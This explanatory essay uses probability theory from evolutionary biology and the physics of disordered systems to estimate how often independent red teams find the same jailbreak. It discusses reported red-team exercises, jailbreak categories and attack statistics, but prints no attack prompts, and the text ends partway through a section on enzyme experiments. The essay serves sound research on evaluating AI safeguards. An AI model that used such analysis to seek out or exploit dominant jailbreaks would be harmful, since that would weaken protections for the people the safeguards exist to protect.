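# Whether independent red teams find the same jailbreaks when a few vulnerabilities dominate

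## What does it mean for two red teams to find the same jailbreak?

A red team is a group that attacks an AI system to find its failures. One kind of failure is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Developers and governments often assign several red teams to the same model, and two teams working without contact may find the same jailbreak or different ones. How often they should agree is partly a question about probability, and population geneticists have studied a closely related question since at least the 1980s. They ask how often separate populations that start from the same state end up with the same mutation.

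The term "red team" comes from US military exercises in the 1960s that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. For AI, a 2023 US executive order described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six published exercises and the research literature and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. The executive order also left open how a team should document what it finds, and nobody can tell whether two teams found the same jailbreak until both have recorded their findings in comparable units.

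Jailbreaks differ in breadth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts them into three kinds. Minor jailbreaks unblock behaviour that is very unlikely to do harm, narrow harmful ones unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours, so they work across many harmful requests with little change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines universal jailbreaks more strictly, as those that let the user deal with the model as if it had no safeguards. In a test of an earlier prototype, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to all ten forbidden queries, a rule that anyone can check.

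Behind a jailbreak lies a vulnerability, the underlying weakness that one or many differently worded jailbreaks exploit. (Security researchers also use "vulnerability" for flaws in ordinary software. Here it means a weakness in the AI system, unless the text says otherwise.)

### Why hire more than one team

In a 2023 survey of AI lab staff by Schuett and others, cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives as one reason that outside experts spot issues the company might otherwise miss. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.) Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) points to governments' expertise in national security.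 In its redeployment post, Anthropic also says that it and its partners aim to find the major jailbreaks before malicious actors do.

These aims can conflict. An outside team adds most to the developer's own testing if it finds vulnerabilities the developer's staff would have missed, but it forestalls an attacker only if it finds the ones that attacker would have found. A developer therefore has reason to want its teams to find different vulnerabilities from one another but the same ones as attackers. Whether it can have both depends on how the chances of discovery are spread across the vulnerabilities.

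Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, three outside organisations attacked its safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts, some by hand and some automated, on the same tasks as Trajectory Labs, and could not produce anything that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan designed its own tasks and ran an automated attacker on them, which got useful information on two of 200 queries.

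Testing of the predecessor model, Fable 5, had given a more lopsided result in June. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty (an open offer of rewards for finds) ran for over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, and that the outside organisations it engaged had not found one on long tasks either. The UK AISI, however, made progress towards one in a brief initial window. That progress could be luck, or it could mean that the AISI team searched differently from the others, which matters for the theory below.

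Some pairs of reports can't show whether independent red teams find the same jailbreaks. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and the UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. The two institutes had different targets, so their findings could hardly have matched.

### When two jailbreaks count as one

When two teams attack the same target and both report a success, whether they found the same jailbreak depends on how strict the comparison is. The strictest comparison requires identical text, which two people writing freely will almost never produce. A looser one requires only that both texts fill in the same template, and a still looser one that they follow the same general strategy. At the loosest level, two jailbreaks count as the same if they exploit the same underlying weakness, even if they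 look nothing alike.

The 11 candidate breaks from Trajectory Labs, which came from 11 sessions on four tasks, could also be counted as ten or one. Anthropic reviewed them and judged that one was a permitted use of the model and that the other ten all relied on one general approach. (None yielded a working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.) If another team had reported a single break that used the same approach on a fifth task, the two teams' findings would have matched completely when compared by approach but not overlapped at all when compared by task.

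Geneticists can also define sameness at several levels. DNA is a string of chemical letters called bases, a gene is a stretch of DNA with a particular function, and a mutation is a change to the bases. If two populations of bacteria both become resistant to an antibiotic, they share a trait, but the resistance may come from the same mutation, from different mutations in the same gene, or from mutations in different genes. In *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution*, Das and Krug (2022) define parallel evolution strictly, as exactly the same mutation spreading through the whole of each replicate population. They note that populations often evolve the same trait through different genetic changes, so biologists will find more agreement when they compare traits than when they compare mutations.

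### The match probability

Suppose a model has m vulnerabilities, at whatever level of description the teams have settled on. Vulnerability i has a discovery weight wᵢ, the probability that it is the first one a team finds. The weights sum to one because a team's first find must be one of the m.

Now let two teams with the same weights search independently. The chance that both find vulnerability i first is wᵢ × wᵢ. With only one first find each, the teams cannot match on two different vulnerabilities at once, so the chances for the separate vulnerabilities simply add up:

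P₂ = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₘ²

This is the match probability. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, derives the same sum for two populations and a repertoire of mutations. An example with five vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Discovery weight | Chance that both teams find it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
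| Total | 1 | 0.415 |

The two teams match about 41 or 42 times in 100. With five equally likely vulnerabilities, they would match only 20 times in 100. Nearly all of the difference comes from vulnerability A, which accounts for 87% of the matches.

Das and Krug use the inverse of P₂, 1/P₂, as the effective number. It is the number of equally likely vulnerabilities that would give the same match probability. Here it is 1/0.415, or about 2.4, so the five uneven vulnerabilities produce matches about as often as two or three equally likely ones would.

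P₂ has a floor. Krug points out that it takes its lowest value, 1/m, when all the weights are equal, and that any variation raises it. The reason is visible if one rewrites the sum as

P₂ = 1/m + Σ(wᵢ − 1/m)²

where the second term adds up the squared distances of the weights from equality. Squares are never negative, so unevenness can only push P₂ up. In the example the floor is 0.2 and the unevenness adds 0.215.

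Krug also asks readers to prove that the largest weight is at least P₂. Replacing one of the two factors in each square with the largest weight cannot lower the sum, and because the weights add to one, the new sum equals the largest weight. So if pairs of teams with the same weights match 40% of the time, some single vulnerability must account for at least 40% of all first finds, even if nobody knows how many vulnerabilities there are.

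The effect of coarser categories also follows from the formula. Merging two vulnerabilities with weights a and b replaces a² + b² with (a + b)², which is larger by 2ab. For instance, counting B and C as one raises P₂ from 0.415 to 0.455. Finer categories lower P₂. If A is a weakness that six templates exploit, each equally likely to be found first, then comparing by template changes A's contribution from 0.36 to six times 0.01. P₂ falls to 0.115 and the effective number rises to 8.7, even though the teams, the model and the jailbreaks found are the same.

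A rate of agreement between red teams means little without the list of categories used to compute it, because a small number of categories guarantees a fairly high rate. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories of harm and four families of automated attack. Two teams with the same weights would match at least a quarter of the time if they were compared only by which attack family gave them their first success. If they were compared by the request on which they first succeeded, the guaranteed minimum would be one in 7,826.

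For k teams, the squares become k-th powers, and Das and Krug write the result as P_k. In the example, three teams all make the same first find with probability 0.225. At least two of the three match about 79% of the time, so a developer with three reports should not be very impressed if two of them match.

### From fixation to discovery

In evolution, the event that corresponds to a first find is fixation. A mutation arises in one individual and spreads through its descendants until every member of the population carries it. Das and Krug start with a uniform population and n possible beneficial mutations, and give mutation i a substitution rate rᵢ, the rate at which it arises and goes on to fix. The probability that it fixes first is its share of the total rate:

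Wᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Discovery is like a race between n alarm clocks, each set to ring at a random moment. A clock that rings on average twice as often as another is twice as likely to ring first. The formula for two populations also applies to two red teams, with discovery weights replacing the Wᵢ and vulnerabilities replacing mutations.

The substitution rate is the rate at which a mutation arises multiplied by the probability that it then fixes. That probability is usually small. In the model Krug uses, a new mutation that gives its carrier a 3% reproductive advantage fixes only about 3% of the time, and otherwise dies out by chance while it is still rare. Similarly, the rate at which a red team finds a vulnerability is how often its attempts touch that vulnerability multiplied by how often those attempts succeed. A weakness touched by one attempt in ten, where one in fifty of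 those attempts succeeds, has the same discovery weight as a weakness touched by one attempt in fifty, where one in ten succeeds. Variation in either factor makes the weights uneven, and P₂ is the same for a given set of weights whichever factor varies.

The analogy with mutations is weaker for effect size, meaning how much a vulnerability yields to an attacker by some stated measure such as success rate, breadth or severity. Das and Krug assume that all mutations arise equally often, which makes their weights proportional to their reproductive advantages. The distribution of effects therefore determines the match probability, P₂, which is high on average but varies widely between systems when a few effects are much larger than the rest. A jailbreak's discovery weight has no such fixed relation to its effect size, and a devastating jailbreak could be very hard to find. Anthropic's draft severity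 scale, published in mid-2026, scores "discoverability" separately from breadth and from the capability an attacker gains, and a technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability however broad it is. Success rate fits the analogy best, and much better than severity, because a team will, other things equal, find a jailbreak sooner if it works more often.

The mapping also brings some assumptions with it.

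Two red teams may be less independent than replicate laboratory populations, which sit in separate flasks and exchange nothing. The teams may have read the same papers, bought the same tools, or hired from each other.

The calculation also assumes that both teams have the same weights. Replicate populations start from the same genotype in the same environment, but Feffer and colleagues found that a red team's make-up and resources shape what it finds. Crowdworkers short of time tended to stay in the risk areas where success came easily, while subject experts chose other areas and went deeper. If two teams have different weights u and v, the match probability is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. If one team has the weights in the table and the other has them in reverse order, so that E has 0.6 and A has 0.05, the chance of a match drops from 0.415 to 0.09, well below the 0.2 when all the weights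 are equal. Differences in access can also give teams different weights. The UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards with unreleased prototypes and internal policy documents that a real attacker would not have. Public competitions, in which many entrants attack one model under common rules, are closer to true replicates than commissioned tests are.

The theory also assumes that every team makes a first find. A population with beneficial mutations available will eventually fix one of them, but a red team has 74 hours, or however long its contract allows, and may find nothing. P₂ is therefore the chance of a match given that both teams found something. If each team independently succeeds half the time, the five-vulnerability model yields a match in about 10% of exercises. P₂ does not cover the agreement between two teams that both find nothing, as happened repeatedly in the search for universal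 jailbreaks in Fable 5.

The simple formula also assumes that beneficial mutations are so rare that each finishes spreading before the next one appears. Das and Krug call this condition somewhat artificial. When several mutations compete at once, those with the largest benefits win more often than the formula predicts, which increases repeatability. Red teams that follow several leads in parallel and report only the strongest would plausibly also find the same jailbreak more often than the formula predicts.

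### First finds, worst finds and whole lists

P₂ concerns the first vulnerability each team finds. People who commission red teams often care about something else, such as whether both teams found the most dangerous flaw, or how much of one report is already in the other. These measures can give different results for the same pair of reports. Suppose A is the most severe of the five vulnerabilities, one team finds A, then C, then D, and the other finds B, then A, then E. Their first finds differ, but their most severe finds match because both teams found A. The two reports list five distinct vulnerabilities and have one in common.

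Comparing two teams' worst finds requires ranking jailbreaks by severity, and in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to do this. Anthropic has drafted its own scale, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with industry partners on a common rating system. Until a standard exists, two teams can find exactly the same jailbreaks and still disagree about which is worst.

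Searching longer tends to make the two teams' lists overlap more, but it doesn't change the chance that their first finds match. If both teams found all five vulnerabilities, their lists would be identical, and so would their worst finds if they ranked the vulnerabilities the same way. The chance that their first finds matched would still be 0.415.

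## What happens to the chance of a match when a few vulnerabilities dominate?

The worked example with five vulnerabilities assumed known discovery weights, but nobody knows the weights for a real model. At most, a developer could hope to learn how the underlying rates are distributed, for instance how often one vulnerability turns up a hundred times as readily as another. Population geneticists have the same problem and treat the rates as random draws. Let s be the rate at which a team finds a given vulnerability. One draw of n rates makes a system, which for red-teaming means one AI model with its n vulnerabilities. Dividing each rate by the sum of all n gives the discovery weights, and the weights give P₂. Each new draw of n rates from the same distribution makes another system with its own P₂, and the average over many systems is the mean match probability, ⟨P₂⟩.

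⟨P₂⟩ is less useful to a developer with only one model when single systems differ widely from the average. Under some distributions of rates they hardly differ from it, while under others almost no system is close to it.

### Rates without extreme values

If all n rates are equal, P₂ is 1/n, the minimum described earlier. In *The Probability of Parallel Evolution*, Orr (2005) calculated that when the rates vary, two populations in identical environments, with n beneficial mutations available to each, fix the same one with a mean probability of 2/(n+1). With 100 mutations, that is about 2%, nearly twice the 1% for equal rates.

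This result is easy to picture for exponentially distributed rates. Dividing n such rates by their sum gives weights that behave like the lengths of the pieces when a stick of length one breaks at n−1 random points. The mean squared length of a piece is 2/(n(n+1)), so the squared lengths of all n pieces add up to 2/(n+1) on average.

Orr's formula holds well beyond the exponential case, for a reason specific to evolution. A mutation is beneficial only if it improves on an organism that is already well adapted, so the benefits come from the far upper end of possible fitness values. Krug notes that the excess over a high threshold is roughly exponential for many distributions, including the normal distribution. No similar argument applies to red-teaming, because a rate of discovery isn't an excess over a threshold, so for red teams the exponential distribution is only a convenient example of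 a light tail.

With a light tail, P₂ also settles on its mean as n grows. To see why, rewrite it as

P₂ = (1/n) × (average of s² over the n rates) / (average of s over the n rates)²

By the law of large numbers, both averages approach fixed values. For exponential rates the ratio approaches 2, so P₂ approaches 2/n in practically every system. Across systems, the standard deviation of P₂ divided by its mean is about 1/√n, or 1% when n is 10,000. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging. The formal condition, given in the review *Spin Glasses*, is that this ratio goes to zero as the system grows. If it doesn't, the quantity is non-self-averaging.

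### Power-law tails

Das and Krug asked what happens when the distribution of rates has a heavy tail, with a density that falls as

A / s^(1+α)

for large s. A sets the scale, and α is the tail exponent. The chance that a rate exceeds s then falls as 1/s^α. If α is 3, doubling the threshold leaves one-eighth as many vulnerabilities above it. If α is 0.5, about 70% of them are still there.

Das and Krug stress that their results hold even when some mutations arise more often than others, provided that the full substitution rate has a power-law tail. This makes the theory usable for red teams, where the tail of the discovery rates matters rather than the tail of severity.

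P₂ changes behaviour at α = 2, below which the mean of s² is infinite, and at α = 1, below which the mean of s is also infinite.

**When α is above 2**, both averages in the formula above still converge, so P₂ still falls as 1/n. The constant in front depends on the distribution. For the Pareto law with minimum 1, which has density α/s^(1+α) for s ≥ 1, P₂ is about 1.8/n at α = 2.5 and 5.8/n at α = 2.1. A tail this heavy can raise the chance of a match, but doubling the number of vulnerabilities still halves it.

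**α between 1 and 2.** The mean falls more slowly:

⟨P₂⟩ ≈ C × n^−(α−1), where C = A Γ(2−α) Γ(α) / ⟨s⟩^α

Here ⟨s⟩ is the mean rate and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Halving the mean match probability takes four times as many vulnerabilities at α = 1.5 and 32 times as many at α = 1.2. At exactly α = 1, the mean falls as 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the number of vulnerabilities.

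When α is below 1, the mean chance of a match levels off at 1 − α as the number of vulnerabilities n grows. At α = 0.5, two independent teams facing a million vulnerabilities match half the time on average.

### Why the largest weight matters so much

These results follow from the size of the largest rate compared with the sum of the others. In *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou estimate the largest of n draws. They divide the range of s into n intervals, each with probability 1/n. On average one draw lands in each interval, so the largest draw typically lies near the start of the top interval. For a power law, the top interval starts where 1/s^α is about 1/n, so the largest rate is about n^(1/α).

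The largest of the n rates grows as n^(1/α). When α is above 1, the sum of all the rates is about n⟨s⟩, so the largest weight is of order n^(1/α−1) and shrinks as n grows. When α is below 1, the sum also grows as n^(1/α), so the largest weight is a sizeable fraction of the total at any n. Adding vulnerabilities adds more rates to the sum, but it also makes an extremely large rate more likely, and the two effects cancel.

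P₂ depends on the squares of the rates, which gives the largest rate even more weight. The largest square is of order n^(2/α), while a sum of n squares ordinarily grows in proportion to n. The largest square is therefore a negligible part of the sum when α is above 2 and a substantial part when α is below 2.

Das and Krug derive the means from a single integral, following a method of the physicist Bernard Derrida. It starts from the identity 1/S² = ∫ x e^(−xS) dx, where S is the sum of the rates and x runs from zero to infinity. Since the rates are independent draws, averaging over systems gives

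⟨P₂⟩ = n ∫ x ⟨e^(−xs)⟩^(n−1) ⟨s² e^(−xs)⟩ dx

For exponential rates with mean 1, the two averages are 1/(1+x) and 2/(1+x)³, and the integral is exactly 2/(n+1), which recovers Orr's result. For a power law with α below 2, the high power n−1 wipes out everything except very small x. There the second average is approximately A Γ(2−α) x^(α−2), because only the tail contributes to it. The first average depends on whether the mean rate exists:

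- If α is above 1, it is about 1 − x⟨s⟩, and its (n−1)th power is about e^(−nx⟨s⟩). Integrating gives C × n^−(α−1).
- If α is below 1, it is about 1 − (A/α) Γ(1−α) x^α. Integrating gives Γ(2−α)/Γ(1−α), which equals 1 − α. Both n and A cancel.

The derivation treats n as a fixed number, but nobody knows n for an AI model. *Asymptotic results on the moments of the ratio of the random sum* (Ladoucette, 2005) studies the same ratio with insurance claims in mind and lets the number of terms vary at random. Under mild conditions, the limit stays the same for α below 1, while for α between 1 and 2 the exponent stays the same but the constant changes.

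### Ten thousand vulnerabilities

Das and Krug estimate that the bacterium *E. coli* potentially has about 10,000 beneficial mutations available. There is no such estimate for the vulnerabilities of an AI model, but we can use the same number for comparison.

| Distribution of the 10,000 rates | Mean P₂ | Standard deviation of P₂ | Median weight of the likeliest vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
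| All equal | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Exponential | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | 0.001 |
| Pareto, α = 2.5 | 0.00018 | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.0045 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

With the number of vulnerabilities held fixed, going from the exponential distribution to a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 makes a match more than 20 times as likely on average, and going to α = 0.5 makes it 2,500 times as likely. The standard deviations grow even faster than the means, and in the two lower Pareto rows they are large enough to make the mean a less reliable guide to any single case.

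### When the mean describes almost no system

At α = 1.5, the mean P₂ is 0.0045, but half of all systems have a P₂ below about 0.0012, and the most likely value is about 0.0007. A few systems with much higher values pull the mean up.

For one vulnerability to take a large share of the weight, its rate must be comparable to the sum of all the others, about n⟨s⟩. The probability that a single rate is that high is proportional to n^−α. Since there are n rates, these exceptional systems occur with a frequency proportional to n × n^−α, which is n^−(α−1). Two teams have a substantial chance of matching in each of them, so the contribution of these systems alone to the mean chance of a match falls with the same exponent as the mean in Das and Krug's formula.

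A typical system has no vulnerability with an exceptionally large weight. Its chance of a match, P₂, is of the order of the largest weight squared, which scales as n^(2/α−2), where n is the number of vulnerabilities. As n grows, this falls faster than the mean P₂ across systems. If n rises from 10,000 to 80,000 at α = 1.5, the typical P₂ drops to 25% of its original value, while the mean drops to about 35%.

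Niwa (2022), in *Reciprocal symmetry breaking in Pareto sampling*, reached the same results while studying fish. In species that spawn enormous numbers of eggs, a few parents may by luck produce a large part of the next generation, and P₂ is then the chance that two randomly chosen young are siblings. Under Niwa's formula for the distribution of weights, with 10,000 terms and α = 1.5, about one system in 20 contains a weight above 0.1, and those weights supply about 60% of the average, ⟨P₂⟩.

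Niwa also calculated that, for α between 1 and 2, the standard deviation of P₂ divided by its mean grows as n^((α−1)/2). At α = 1.5, the standard deviation is about five times the mean with 10,000 vulnerabilities and about 16 times with a million. So a system with more vulnerabilities has a less predictable match probability relative to its mean, even though a larger collection usually makes an average more dependable.

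This also affects the effective number of equally likely vulnerabilities, 1/P₂. Inverting the mean P₂ of 0.0045 gives about 220, but the median system has an effective number of more than 800. Niwa gives the most probable effective number as 1/(2−α)², which is 4 at α = 1.5 whatever n is. This is not a typical value, because the approximate density it comes from falls slowly over a very long range above the peak. By the same approximation, fewer than one system in 100 has an effective number below 10. Anyone who quotes an effective number for a class of models should therefore say which average they used.

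The problem is milder between α = 2 and α = 3. The mean falls as 1/n, as it does for light tails, but Ladoucette's theorems imply that the variance relative to the squared mean still grows, as n^(3−α). This is why the standard deviation in the table is about twice the mean at α = 2.5. Most of this spread comes from fewer than one system in 10,000, and in nearly all the rest P₂ is reasonably close to its mean. A developer could safely ignore this spread, but at α = 1.5 the exceptions are common enough to encounter.

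### When one vulnerability can take most of the weight

For α below 1, domination by one vulnerability is ordinary. The distribution of P₂ reaches a fixed shape as n grows, and the shape is broad. Derrida and Mottishaw (2024), in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models*, give its first two moments (with μ in place of α):

⟨P₂⟩ = 1 − α and ⟨P₂²⟩ = (1 − α)(3 − 2α)/3

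Subtracting the square of the first moment from the second moment gives a variance of α(1−α)/3. At α = 0.5 the variance is 0.083, so the standard deviation is 0.29 around a mean of 0.5. Increasing n does not reduce the standard deviation.

Suppose two separate pairs of red teams attack the same model. If P₂ were 0.5 in every system, both pairs would match a quarter of the time. With α = 0.5, P₂ varies between systems, and both pairs match a third of the time. The difference between a third and a quarter is the variance of P₂. A match in one pair makes it more likely that the model has a dominant vulnerability, and hence that the other pair will match too.

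The whole list of weights also has a known limiting law, the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over decreasing lists of positive numbers that add up to one. Pitman and Yor (1997) describe its two-parameter form in *The two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet distribution derived from a stable subordinator*. Independent rates with a power-law tail lead to the case in which the first parameter is α and the second is zero. The limit depends on the rates only through their tail exponent, so the shape of the distribution among ordinary, hard-to-find vulnerabilities makes no difference.

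Pitman and Yor also show how to build such a list, ranked from largest to smallest, using the ratio of each weight to the one before it. These ratios are independent of one another, and the j-th ratio is below r with probability r^(jα). At α = 0.5, the median ratio of the second-largest weight to the largest is 1/4, and the median ratio of the third to the second is 1/2. There is a 32% chance that the second is less than a tenth of the largest.

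Under the same distribution with α = 0.5, one vulnerability accounts for more than half of the total discovery weight in about 64% of systems, and for more than 90% of it in about 21% of systems.

The mean of 1 − α can also be derived from the weight of the first team's find, because that weight is the chance that the second team matches it. According to Pitman and Yor, a weight picked in this way has a beta distribution with parameters 1 − α and α, and therefore a mean of 1 − α. At α = 0.5 the distribution is U-shaped. About a fifth of first finds have a weight above 0.9, so a second team would have a more than 90% chance of repeating them, and another fifth have a weight below 0.1.

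Das and Krug therefore conclude that heavy tails make evolution more repeatable within a system, because a few mutations dominate, but also make it harder to infer one system's repeatability from that measured in a closely related system. To apply this to red teams, suppose that two AI models have equally many vulnerabilities, with rates that follow the same law at α = 0.5. Pairs of teams might match 20% of the time on one model and 80% on the other, and both figures would be within about one standard deviation of the mean, so the gap would not be evidence that one developer had built its safeguards differently.

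### More than two teams

For heavy tails Das and Krug found a simple rule that connects the averages of P_k, the chance that k teams all make the same first find:

⟨P_(k+1)⟩ / ⟨P_k⟩ = 1 − α/k

The formula holds for k of 2 or more and α below k, in the limit of large n, and contains neither n nor the scale A. At α = 0.5, two teams match with probability 0.5, three with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and four with probability 0.375 × 0.833 = 0.3125. Ten teams would all make the same first find 18.5% of the time. For large k, the probability falls roughly as 1/k^α, whereas with a light tail it falls by a factor of about n for each added team.

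The ratio on the left is the chance that, after k teams have attacked a system and all made the same first find, one more team will make that find too. When α = 1.5 and there are 10,000 vulnerabilities, two teams match only 0.45% of the time on average, but once two have matched, a third matches them with probability 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. That is more than 50 times the chance of a match between two teams on a system nobody knows anything about. If the third team does match, a fourth will match half the time.

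Most of this jump occurs because a system on which two teams have just matched probably has a dominant vulnerability. Such systems are rare, but they produce most of the matches. With exponential rates, almost no systems have a dominant vulnerability, and the chance that a third team agrees rises only from 0.0002 to 0.0003.

In principle, one could use the rule to measure α. Rearranging it for k = 2 gives α = 2 × (1 − ⟨P₃⟩/⟨P₂⟩), which requires only the frequencies of two-team and three-team matches. But Das and Krug warn that the averages need large datasets, which is why they didn't use this method on their own antibiotic resistance data. Red-teaming would need many different models, each attacked by at least three independent teams that described their finds in the same categories. Ten teams on a single model would not be enough, because they would only estimate P₂ and P₃ for that model,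 and these can be far from the averages.

### Log-normal rates

Real discovery rates need not follow a power law. A common alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Romeo and colleagues point out that this distribution arises when many independent factors multiply, whatever the distribution of each factor. A discovery rate is already the product of how often attempts touch the vulnerability and how often they succeed, and each of these may be a product of other factors. The log-normal is therefore a natural guess, but we would need data to know which distribution jailbreaks actually follow.

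All the moments of a log-normal distribution are finite, so the argument for light tails applies when there are enough vulnerabilities. The ratio of ⟨s²⟩ to ⟨s⟩² is e^(σ²), so P₂ approaches e^(σ²)/n as n grows, but it can take many vulnerabilities before this approximation is accurate.

Romeo and colleagues studied electric currents through very thin insulating layers, where the total current is a sum of n log-normal contributions. They found that the sum is close to n times the mean only when n is much larger than e^(σ²) − 1. P₂ also contains a sum of squares. The square of a log-normal quantity is also log-normal, with σ doubled, so the relative variance of the sum of squares is (e^(4σ²) − 1)/n. The table shows how many vulnerabilities are needed to reduce the relative variance to 1, which is still a very large spread.

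| σ | Limit of n × P₂ | n needed for the sum of rates | n needed for the sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 54 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 8 | 8,100 |
| 2 | 55 | 54 | 8.9 million |
| 2.5 | 518 | 517 | 72 billion |

At σ = 2, the variance stays large until there are millions of vulnerabilities, and it takes close to a billion to bring the standard deviation down to 10%. This happens even though the spread in rates doesn't sound extreme, with roughly the middle two-thirds of vulnerabilities having rates between about one-seventh and seven times the median.

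The relative variance is a strict test, because a few unusual systems can inflate it. A less strict test is how many vulnerabilities a typical system needs before it contains any of the high rates that contribute much of ⟨s²⟩. Half of ⟨s²⟩ comes from rates whose logarithm is more than 2σ standard deviations above the mean. At σ = 2 that is four standard deviations, which only about one rate in 32,000 exceeds. A system with 10,000 vulnerabilities has about a 27% chance of containing at least one such rate. P₂ is therefore below e^(σ²)/n in most systems of this size and far above it in a few, much as with a power law.

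At z standard deviations above the median, the density of a log-normal distribution falls at the same rate as that of a power law with exponent α = z/σ. When σ = 2, α is 1 at two standard deviations and 2 at four, so a system behaves as if α were below 2 until it has tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. A developer with a few hundred known vulnerabilities could hardly tell the two distributions apart, and the choice between them would make little difference when predicting matches on that scale.

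Values of σ around 2 are plausible. In *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability*, Sun and Lind (2023) modelled the rates of individual bacterial mutations as log-normal and found experimental data compatible with a median rate more than ten times lower than the mean. The mean of a log-normal distribution exceeds its median by a factor of e^(σ²/2), so a tenfold gap corresponds to σ = 2.15. Sun and Lind chose the log-normal because it fits what biologists generally know about mutation rates (most are low, some are much higher, and none is zero), which is weaker support than a test against other distributions would provide.

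### Power laws that stop

Jailbreak discovery rates have an upper limit, because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and a team can make only so many attempts an hour. Any power law for these rates must therefore have an upper cutoff, which makes all its moments finite. For large enough n, P₂ then falls as 1/n again and stays close to its mean.

Suppose the rates follow a power law from 1 up to a maximum M. The largest of n rates is about n^(1/α) as long as that is below M, so until n reaches about M^α, the system behaves as if the power law had no maximum.

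If success rates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 and teams try all vulnerabilities equally often, M is 10,000. At α = 0.5, the cutoff begins to matter at only about 100 vulnerabilities. Well above that number, P₂ is about 34/n, which is 0.034 for 1,000 vulnerabilities and 0.0034 for 10,000. Without the cutoff, the mean of P₂ would be 0.5 in both cases. The cutoff lowers P₂ because dozens of vulnerabilities have success rates near the maximum, and none of them can have a much higher rate than the others.

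At α = 1.5, the same cutoff does not affect a typical system until it has about a million vulnerabilities. But it lowers the mean in smaller systems too, because it removes the rare, very large vulnerabilities that contribute much of that mean. With 10,000 vulnerabilities, ⟨P₂⟩ drops from 0.0045 to about 0.003.

The theory's prediction that the match probability never falls, however many vulnerabilities there are, is therefore a mathematical limit that no real set of jailbreaks can reach. For a given range of success rates, it is a good guide only when there are few vulnerabilities, so its accuracy also depends on how finely they are described. A list of 50 broad weaknesses could behave like a true power law with α = 0.5, while a list of 10,000 particular prompts with the same range of success rates would not.

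### The origin in the physics of disordered systems

Physicists found this behaviour in spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the forces between atoms have random signs and strengths. At low temperature a spin glass can settle into one of many arrangements. Derrida and Mottishaw recount that in 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed describing these materials by the overlap between two copies of the same sample, meaning how similar the copies' arrangements are. Physicists at first expected the overlap to have the same value, up to a sign, in almost every very large sample.

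Giorgio Parisi's solution of a standard model, which he began in 1979, implied instead that the distribution of overlaps differs from sample to sample, even when the samples are infinitely large. His method was unconventional (it used matrices whose size is not a whole number), and physicists took several years to understand what the result meant. Mathematicians took longer to prove it.

The same result was easier to check in the random energy model, a simpler model that Derrida introduced in 1980. Each arrangement has an energy drawn independently at random, and the system is more likely to be in arrangements with lower energy. The chance of finding two copies in the same arrangement is again a sum of squared weights. In 1985 Derrida and Gérard Toulouse calculated the statistics of this chance directly and confirmed the result from Parisi's method. Derrida and Mottishaw show that, below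 a critical temperature, the weights in this model are those of independent draws from a power law, up to a change of scale. The tail exponent α is the temperature divided by the critical temperature, so α = 0.5 at half the critical temperature.

Researchers soon found non-self-averaging in simpler settings. *Critical percolation and lack of self-averaging in disordered models* calls broken objects perhaps the most intuitive example. If an object breaks at random into pieces of very unequal size, the chance that two random points lie in the same piece varies from one object to the next, no matter how many pieces there are.

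Physicists disagree about whether real spin glasses behave this way. *Non-Mean-Field Behavior of Realistic Spin Glasses* argues that non-self-averaging appears to be confined to idealised models in which every atom interacts with every other, and rules it out for materials with short-range forces. This objection depends on how atoms in a real material interact across space, so it does not affect the random energy model's arithmetic of independent draws, which Das and Krug applied to mutations.

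## Do evolution experiments show the predicted pattern?

Biologists have measured enough individual mutations in one enzyme, TEM-1, to calculate a match probability from data instead of an assumed distribution. TEM-1 protects the bacterium *E. coli* from penicillin-like antibiotics by breaking them down. It hardly works against cefotaxime, a more modern antibiotic, but many single changes to its gene improve it, and a few improve it enormously.

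### 48 mutations in one enzyme

For *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme*, Schenk, Szendro and colleagues (2012) copied the enzyme's gene with an error-prone method, put the copies into bacteria and collected 864 colonies that grew at a low dose of cefotaxime. They sequenced the gene in 310 of these colonies and found 48 different single mutations that raised resistance. Based on how often the same mutations recurred, they estimated that at least 87 of the 2,583 possible single-letter changes are beneficial (95% confidence interval 75 to 189).

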